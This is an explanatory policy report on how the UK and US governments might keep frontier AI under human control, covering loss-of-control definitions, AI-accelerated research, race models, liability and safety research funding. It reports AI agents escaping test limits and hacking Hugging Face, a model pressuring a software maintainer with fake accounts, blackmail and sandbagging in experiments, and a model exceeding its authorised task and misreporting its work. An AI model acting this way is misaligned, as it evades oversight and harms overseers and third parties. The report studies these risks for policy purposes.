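# What governments can do to keep AI development under human control: research funding, standards and regulation in the UK and the US

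## What losing control of AI means and why it became a matter for governments

People control an AI system when they can reliably direct it, correct it and shut it down, and they lose control when they no longer can. The idea is older than the computer. Alan Turing cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* the one time he wrote about it, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). Governments took the matter up jointly in November 2023, when the UK invited states and AI companies to a summit at Bletchley Park. The countries there signed a declaration on "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", as quoted by the House of Lords Library. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point".

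The systems in question are frontier models, general-purpose AI models at least as capable as the most advanced models of their time. The companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers, though each law sets its own threshold, based on computing power or revenue. Many frontier models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks by running programs and using the internet with little supervision. Alignment is the degree to which such a system pursues what its developers and users intend, and also the research that aims to make it do so. Poor alignment matters more when a system is harder to stop, so people tend to discuss alignment and control together.

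### Two routes

The usual account of how people could lose control of AI comes from the International AI Safety Report, which the Bletchley countries commissioned to review the science. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The 2025 edition, which the Lords Library summarises, distinguishes between passive and active loss of control.

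In passive loss of control, people stop overseeing an AI system because its decisions come too fast or are too opaque to follow, because staff trust it more than they should (automation bias), or because competitors have automated the same work and nobody wants to fall behind. A welfare ministry could lose control of its own decisions this way even if its software did exactly what its designers wanted.

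In active loss of control, the AI system itself undermines human oversight. Someone may have built it to do so, out of malice or to protect it from interference. It can also happen by accident, when developers give a model a goal that doesn't fully capture what they want and human supervision gets in the way of that goal. The model might then lie, hide information or "sandbag", which means underperforming on tests so that testers underrate it. The Lords Library cites an experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues in which models given harmless business goals at a fictional company resorted to blackmail, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands.

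There is no agreed threshold for how severe a situation must be to count as loss of control. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report applied the term only when AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and the 2026 edition requires that regaining it be "either extremely costly or impossible". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), sets a much lower threshold: people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, since on a loose reading even a chatbot that gets round a guardrail has escaped control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for a common definition in AI research and in other safety-critical industries and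 found none.

The definition of loss of control matters to more than specialists because legislators have put the term into law. California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers must report, so what a company has to tell the state depends on how the term is defined.

### AI that builds AI

Burnham based his warning mainly on the fact that AI companies now use their models to build the next ones. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the day he spoke, describes how agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects propose ideas and test them. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. As models become more capable, they can do more of this work, which in turn produces more capable models. The term "recursive self-improvement" refers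 to AI systems building better AI systems with less and less human involvement, though the institute reserves it for the end point, where no human needs to intervene.

Much of this is internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model inside the company before releasing it to the public, or without releasing it at all. A model can therefore shape its successor before any customer or outside tester has seen it.

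The AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a research body inside the British government. It tests frontier models and studies ways of keeping them under control, but it is not a regulator. In a four-page letter dated 29 November 2026, its director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, told the prime minister that companies were already using AI to develop new models (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham had the letter published the next day. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares, and that AI led 26 per cent of research and development work at Anthropic in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

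Both numbers come from the companies, and neither measures quite what a government would want to know. OpenAI's measures usage by its price, and usage could rise even if the agents achieved little. Anthropic's depends on what its staff count as leading a piece of work.

METR, an independent organisation that measures AI abilities, examined more directly whether the models are improving faster as a result. Anthropic gave it access to internal data. As Anthropic's UK head told MPs on 4 December (White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*), METR found that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI, with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic broadly agrees. Anthropic withheld material it regards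 as commercially sensitive from the published version, and White accepted that this makes the work hard for others to verify. invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had an interest in appearing to accelerate. But the share sale also gave it a reason to be accurate, because a company is legally liable for false statements in a share-sale filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, reports that Anthropic warned in this filing that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

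The speed of AI development matters more because nobody can guarantee how the models will behave. De Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for making a model reliably do what its developers want. They saw no reliable evidence that present safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Developers can train a model to behave well and test whether it does, but it may behave differently outside the test. In 85 per cent of runs in AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected that it was being tested. Meanwhile, the abilities that would make a misbehaving model dangerous are growing. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports from the letter that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete on its own had been doubling every eight months, that by February the doubling time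 had fallen below five months, and that the strongest models since then are improving faster still.

The directors' main conclusion is more guarded than the headlines it produced. They believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) shows that Burnham included these qualifications when he read the conclusion to MPs. The letter ends by saying that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way", a passage quoted by Self (2026) in *Burnham*. For those who favour early action, that is the reason not to wait for proof. It also makes the warning hard to test, because the absence of clear evidence today counts for little against it. AISI's own primer acknowledges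 that there are reasons why progress could slow down.

### What changed during 2026

A year earlier, officials described loss of control as a future risk. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote in a 2025 letter about AISI that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. On 16 October 2025, the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, raised the prospect of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control" in his annual threat update. He said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios and that AI might never mean harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause it.

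McCallum's remark led to a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026. According to the Lords Library's briefing for the debate, experts agreed that AI systems were not capable of undermining human control at the time. Some systems had begun to show rudimentary versions of the abilities needed to do so, and AISI had reported in December 2025 that some of those abilities were improving. Experts disagreed about whether and when active loss of control would become a significant risk.

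Six months later, agents were escaping their limits at a real company. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described the best-known case in a letter to the AI minister on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and they hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) date the first escapes to May, when agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI and reached the internet. OpenAI gave its public account at the end of July, and in August it emerged that events had been much worse than the first announcements implied. These writers are campaigners who expect advanced AI to kill everyone, and their telling reflects that view, but they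 link their chronology to accounts by OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR.

AISI had its own incident in July. It was testing the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

Whether any of this was loss of control depends on the definition. It was not under the strict 2026 definition, because the agents' runs ended and ending them did not require extreme sacrifices. Under the European definition, the OpenAI case looks like a brief and partial example, since for a time people were not reliably directing those agents. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adds that a system that actively resists correction is much harder to recover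 from than one that is merely unpredictable. The agents that summer worked around restrictions, which is less serious than defeating a determined attempt to switch them off but goes well beyond what the January briefing described.

The cyberattack that forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline in November is a different problem from AI agents escaping human control. Burnham told MPs that it was "enabled using AI tools", which suggests that people used AI deliberately, though investigators had not yet established who they were. Governments could still face attacks of this kind even if they stopped every agent from escaping.

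### A disputed likelihood, and two governments

The incidents have shifted the debate about how likely loss of control is, but they haven't settled it. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* records that experts' views on the chance of losing control vary widely. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI ends the human species within ten years above 10 per cent. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that his estimate reached the House of Commons in September. For an opposing view, the Lords Library points to a 2023 essay in the Economist by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and others, whose headline called such fears overdone. Nobody can check estimates like Hubinger's against past cases, because there are none. The events of summer 2026 do provide evidence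 on a narrower question, showing that some agents will get round restrictions that stand between them and a task.

The British and American governments have drawn opposite conclusions. Burnham wants other countries to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and plans to seek a G20 agreement in 2027. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Researchers normally use that term only for a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, so readers now need to take care with the term in American official documents. But Trump said in December that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that" (Giella,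 *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

AISI's American counterpart is CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. CAISI was formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) gives its new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

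### What a state might owe its citizens

A government that takes the warning seriously still has to decide what to do about it, and "keeping humans in control" can mean at least three different tasks.

A government can fund research into how to make AI models consistently do what their developers intend. If no known method achieves this, a law cannot usefully require companies to use one until somebody finds it. AISI's alignment team already funds such research, but this funding does not require companies to change anything.

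A government can set standards by getting agreement on what loss of control is, what a test has to cover and how much evidence is enough. RAND, a research organisation that the British government commissioned to study the problem, recommended in July 2025 that governments and developers start by establishing a clear shared definition of loss of control. A careful company can follow a standard and outsiders can use it to assess the company, but companies may ignore a standard that is not enforced.

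A government can also compel companies to disclose information or test their systems. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted text of the METR report on the company, and White declined. Byrne wrote back the same day (Byrne (2026), in a letter also headed *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*) to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial secrecy may justify withholding a document from publication but not from a committee doing its job. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wants legislation that would go much further and make testing before release mandatory. One can support generous research funding and still think compulsion premature while so little is known about what works. The drawback, as Byrne's correspondence shows, is that for now the company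 decides how much of the evidence Parliament sees.

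## Should the state take responsibility, or can companies and courts be relied on?

Letting companies control the evidence would be tolerable if they had strong enough reasons to be careful. A developer whose model escaped and did serious damage would lose customers and staff and might face ruinous lawsuits, and several company leaders say publicly that they take the danger seriously. Supporters of state action think these reasons are too weak given the danger, and most of their arguments come from standard economics.

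### Why a company might take too much risk

Most of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people outside the firm that caused it. Suppose a firm worth $500 billion is about to train a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, and a delay costing $20 billion would remove the risk. Society's expected loss is 1 per cent of $10 trillion, or $100 billion, so society would gain from the delay. But the firm cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most 1 per cent of $500 billion, or $5 billion, and its shareholders would not pay $20 billion to avoid that. With these figures, the firm would delay only if it put the chance of disaster above 4 per cent, while society would want the delay at anything above 0.2 per cent.

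The example assumes that somebody knows the probability, that the delay removes the risk instead of postponing it, and that no rival trains the same model in the meantime. It also assumes that the firm cares only about expected profit, although a large enough disaster would hurt its managers too. Finally, the $20 billion has to cover everything people lose by waiting, including the harm to patients who would have benefited from an earlier discovery. That harm can be real. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

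The probability matters most. If it is 0.1 per cent, society's expected loss falls to $10 billion, which is less than the delay would cost. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe to within a factor of ten, so people who accept the example's reasoning can still disagree about what a government should do.

The limit on what a firm can lose also matters only when the harm costs more than the firm is worth. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The most valuable companies could in principle pay for a good part of that, but they could not if the damage were much worse.

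Safety knowledge is a separate problem because a company that discovers a better way to align models pays the full cost, while its rivals can use the method for free once the company publishes it. Economists call such knowledge a public good and expect companies to produce too little of it. Amodei sees the copying as an advantage. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a sequel to the first essay, describes a "race to the top" in which good practices spread because recruits and customers reward them. Amodei asks new staff to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

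Pressure from recruits and customers can work only on practices they can see, and many precautions are not visible to them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead. Customers cannot check whether a developer is paying for such monitoring, so a rival that skipped it could charge less without losing business over it.

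### The race between developers

Competition makes each of these problems worse. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing everyone down together.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure mathematically as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes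 a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter *µ* determines how much skill matters. When *µ* is large, ability decides the race and a team gains little by dropping its precautions, but when *µ* is small, a team can get ahead by doing so.

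Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it might have won anyway, and its winning system would now be more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The teams stop lowering safety when the gain and loss are equal, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero once *µ* is at least *en*.

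Armstrong and colleagues solve two other cases. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so the weakest teams take the most risk. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. In both cases, safety cannot exceed 1. With *µ* set to 1, the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

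| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More rivals and more enmity raise the risk, with one exception. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes it less likely that a weak, reckless one wins. Surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams know nothing about who is ahead, because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay in front.

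Armstrong and colleagues suggest remedies that include building trust, merging teams and favouring lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage. Their model also supports a safety requirement that binds every team. In all three cases the most capable team wins, as it would if everyone took full precautions, so the requirement would make the result safer without changing the order of finish. The teams in the model cut corners even though they count a disaster as a total loss to themselves, whereas in the example of the $500 billion firm the danger comes from ignoring outsiders.

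The percentages are not forecasts. The model has a single finish line and assumes that safety always slows developers down. In an online discussion of the paper with Armstrong, one reader objected that developers need a certain amount of safety for their systems to work at all. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, use self-driving cars to make a similar point in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Waymo was careful and prospered, while Uber and Cruise left the business after serious accidents. But California suspended Cruise's permits before its owner gave up on it, so market forces alone did not drive Cruise out.

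### What courts can do

A government can tell a company in advance what precautions to take, or it can let victims sue afterwards and rely on the company to work out how to avoid lawsuits. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine which is better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

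Companies usually understand their own activities better than officials do, which is a reason to rely on liability rather than regulation. This reasoning applies only partly to frontier AI. Developers know far more about their models than governments do, but as AISI's directors told the British prime minister, nobody has a reliable way to make the models behave as intended. A company cannot properly weigh a risk that it doesn't understand.

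However, companies' limited ability to pay damages and their chance of escaping a lawsuit both favour state regulation over reliance on the courts. The worked example shows why ability to pay matters. Companies may escape a lawsuit because a victim of a cyberattack may never learn that an AI agent carried it out, or whose agent it was, and the damage might be spread over millions of people who each lost too little to sue. There might also be no functioning courts after a catastrophe.

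Regulation and the courts are more evenly matched on running costs. Courts cost nothing until somebody is hurt, which saves a lot of money when accidents are rare. But only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so supervising them would be cheap compared with inspecting every restaurant or building site.

In an earlier version of the article, Shavell (1983) concludes that the law should leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. Frontier AI looks more like one of these hazardous activities. A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell 1984), shows that neither liability nor regulation alone produces the right level of care, because regulators lack information and companies that cause harm may not be sued or may be unable to pay. Using both is generally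 better, since a regulator can set a minimum for everyone and the threat of lawsuits can push the more dangerous companies above it.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that liability could do much more to reduce such risk if legislators and judges changed the law. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when no one can name the precaution that would have worked. Weil would treat the training and use of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that the developer pays for harm whether or not it was careless. He would also require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect them.

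Weil's most original proposal deals with harm too large for any company to pay for. When a model causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages that reflect the possible catastrophe. The company would then pay for the risk it took while it still has the money.

Suppose the $500 billion firm in the earlier example also has a 20 per cent chance of causing a minor accident of the same kind, and the delay would prevent that too. Punitive damages of $475 billion for the minor accident would add $95 billion to the firm's expected loss, bringing the total to society's $100 billion. A little over $75 billion would be enough to persuade the firm to delay. But if the minor accident had only a 2 per cent chance, the court would need to threaten more than $750 billion, which the firm doesn't have. The scheme therefore works only if small accidents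 are much more common than disasters and have similar causes.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the kind of case Weil has in mind. By Amodei's account, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so OpenAI would have little to fear from ordinary compensation. The punitive damages Weil proposes would reflect what a more capable swarm might have done. But the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and because it based that limit on the constitution, an ordinary statute might not lift it. English courts award punitive damages only in a few narrow kinds of case. Lawsuits can also take years, while developers now replace their models every few months.

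### Who has the right to decide

Even a perfectly prudent company's authority would be open to question. Frontier developers are making choices that could affect everyone, but the public did not elect them and cannot remove them. Some developers accept this. Amodei writes that society "must have a say in how this technology is used", and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

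American opinion favours more caution. In an AP-NORC poll of 8 October 2026, 64 per cent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found 73 per cent somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People elsewhere may see it differently. A 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

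These numbers make it hard to argue that the public is content to leave the matter to the companies. They don't show which law people want, or how much delay to medical progress they would accept in return. The legitimacy argument is about who decides, so an elected government that considers the risks and chooses to regulate lightly also satisfies it. Voters who dislike that choice can replace the government.

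### The case against regulation

Many opponents of regulation accept that markets fail but deny that governments would do better. One of their reasons is that officials know less than the companies, and what they know quickly goes out of date. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a full day to say hello. He notes that four years earlier the models could hardly write one sensible line of code, and that they now do most of the programming at the leading developers. A law that prescribed particular tests could be obsolete before it came into force.

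Governments can become better informed, as Britain did by founding AISI. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside each frontier company with roughly an employee's access, as banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Some rules also need little expertise to apply, such as a fixed waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one. The objection that governments know too little is still strong against rules that require fine judgement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports giving government the power to block dangerous models but expects its decisions to be disputed, because the science of assessing the risks is so immature.

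A second worry is that the largest companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, often because it keeps competitors out. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of doing this. Audits and embedded evaluators would burden a small company more than a large one.

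Some of Anthropic's proposals don't fit the accusation well. A waiting period for models significantly more capable than earlier ones would mostly restrain the leading developer. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further. A company trying to escape strict rules would normally want federal law to limit what states can do. Legislators can also exempt small developers by setting thresholds for computing power or revenue.

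The dispute about regulatory capture reveals a conflict of aims. In the race model, fewer competitors usually means less danger, so people worried about a race would welcome a rule that drove out smaller companies. The same rule would alarm people who worry about concentrated power, because they want more competitors.

The state may also misuse the control it gains. An official who can forbid the release of a model can use that power to punish a company for its politics or to extract favours, and critics in the United States cite the present administration's treatment of AI companies. A government could also quietly exempt its own military or surveillance systems. Amodei would let the state block models that pose an unacceptable risk to the public, but only through a defined administrative process that guards against arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland sees "many huge problems" with such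 a power but still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh public risks against their own gains. That preference is reasonable where courts can overrule the executive and officials obey them, but elsewhere the critics have the better argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a deeper objection in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world over decades, about as fast as electricity or the internet did, because hospitals, banks and factories adopt new methods slowly and have good reasons to. They think people will keep control by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. Governments should therefore concentrate on resilience, society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, by defending computer networks, detecting disease outbreaks early and maintaining working institutions. They argue that restricting who may build powerful models would concentrate the technology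 in a few hands and leave society more fragile when the restriction failed.

The events of 2026 have weakened part of this argument. Slow adoption by hospitals offers little protection when the dangerous use is inside the developer's own research department, and in July the agents escaped from a test run by OpenAI itself. According to the companies' figures, AI is speeding up AI research, which depends much less on the habits of the wider economy. Defenders of Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the July attack did very little damage and that society coped.

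Their practical advice is sounder than their forecast. Strong network defences are useful against a criminal, a hostile state or an escaped AI agent, so a government can pay for them without first settling the argument about superintelligence. The disagreement is over whether resilience is enough. It would be enough for accidents that leave time to recover, but not if a loss of control were permanent.

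### What companies have done on their own

In 2026 the leading developers held back several times without a law requiring it, contrary to what the example of the $500 billion firm would suggest. On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* raised concerns about the Hugging Face incident and about preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company's safety framework classes as critical. A safety framework is a developer's published account of which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the same day that the company was pausing frontier training efforts and moving resources to safety.

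In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further and talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that the rivals might be hard to persuade. The companies might also need the state's permission, because competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

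Later that month OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and how it reported what it had done. This is good evidence that a company's own tests can stop a product. OpenAI gave up little commercially, though, because it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

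Anthropic's decision was different because no accident or bad test result prompted it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei said the company had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and security than it had at the time. It particularly wanted to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to alignment and related projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before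 using it for research into making later models more capable.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay's effect on AI progress. Lifland reports that its median estimate is a postponement of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

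The same group estimates that the 14-day wait would have a larger effect if the company kept to it throughout the coming acceleration, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but even a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would continue working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

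The two estimates are not independent because both rest on one model of a process that nobody has observed, and Lifland describes his numbers as highly uncertain. They also measure how much time the training delay gains, which was not its main purpose. If six weeks of work makes the weights much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it slows nothing. But it gains very little time compared with the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in his September essay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless.

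Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, however. Caution may be good for business, as expected in a race to the top, or investors may have judged, like the forecasters, that the delay would change very little.

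People inside the companies are less reassured. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, draws on conversations with more than two dozen sources. They said that internal models had become difficult or impossible to contain in some tests, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees with direct knowledge said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The sources are anonymous, and worried staff are more likely than others to talk to a reporter. But they describe systems that outsiders cannot examine, and Anthropic did not dismiss the concern. Its spokesperson said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that the company might slow down even if doing so hurt it.

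Staff at both companies have also discussed keeping the strongest models for internal use only. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse. But customers, whose choices are supposed to reward good behaviour, would not see the models, and the models could still do damage. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased.

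The companies now say that they cannot do this alone. Amodei has proposed principles for a federal law. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's November post, in which the company says its own pause hurt its competitive position and warns that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. OpenAI wants all developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before they cross agreed thresholds, though it doesn't specify where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass. Both companies would gain from rules that slowed their rivals, so their support doesn't prove that the rules are wise, but it does suggest that they regard the competitive pressure as real. For now, each company still sets its own limits. Amodei has said that Anthropic will postpone its next training run again if it needs to, but the company itself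 will decide whether that is necessary.

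## Paying for safety research

In February 2026, a parliamentarian asked how the British government was coordinating its preparations for loss of control. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) replied as AI minister and mostly discussed research. He cited AISI's studies of how models might evade control and a fund of up to £27 million for outside scientists, and said ministers would legislate where the evidence showed serious gaps.

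Funding safety research is the least contentious thing a government can do about AI, because it forbids nothing and costs little compared with other public spending. Its effect depends on who chooses the research questions and whether developers use the findings.

### How public money becomes research

A government can employ scientists or fund outside research, and AISI does both. The House of Lords Library describes two AISI teams that work on loss of control. The control team designs routines to stop a model doing harm even if it is untrustworthy, for example by having an AI monitor flag suspicious actions for a person to audit. The alignment team tries to make models trustworthy, mainly by funding outside work on training methods that reward the right behaviour. Those methods have to work with little human supervision, because people will not be able to check everything a more capable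 model does.

The alignment team funds research mainly through the Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025 with about £15 million. AISI published a list of open problems and invited researchers from any discipline to propose work on them.

Some of the problems came out of AISI's own research on "debate", in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Researchers hope that a judge who could not find a flaw alone will recognise it once an opponent points it out. In 2025 AISI researchers sketched a debate-based safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They listed the gaps in the sketch for others to work on. One known weakness of debate is that a dishonest debater can split a false claim into so many steps that nobody can find the bad one. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios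 Piliouras proposed a variant in which the opponent puts a probability on each step. They proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can then win without needing far more computing power than its rival. The proof applies to idealised debaters, and researchers still have to show that the variant helps with a real model.

According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, successful applicants received between £50,000 and £1 million. They could also get cloud computing, regular advice from one of the institute's researchers and, for ideas with commercial promise, private investment. By 20 February 2026, when ministers announced the first grants, the fund had grown to £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries, an average of £450,000 per project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition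 to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, several charities and public bodies in Canada and Australia also contributed, so British taxpayers are paying for only part of the work. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that the Canadian institute CIFAR put in $1 million for four projects, worth up to $165,000 a year each.

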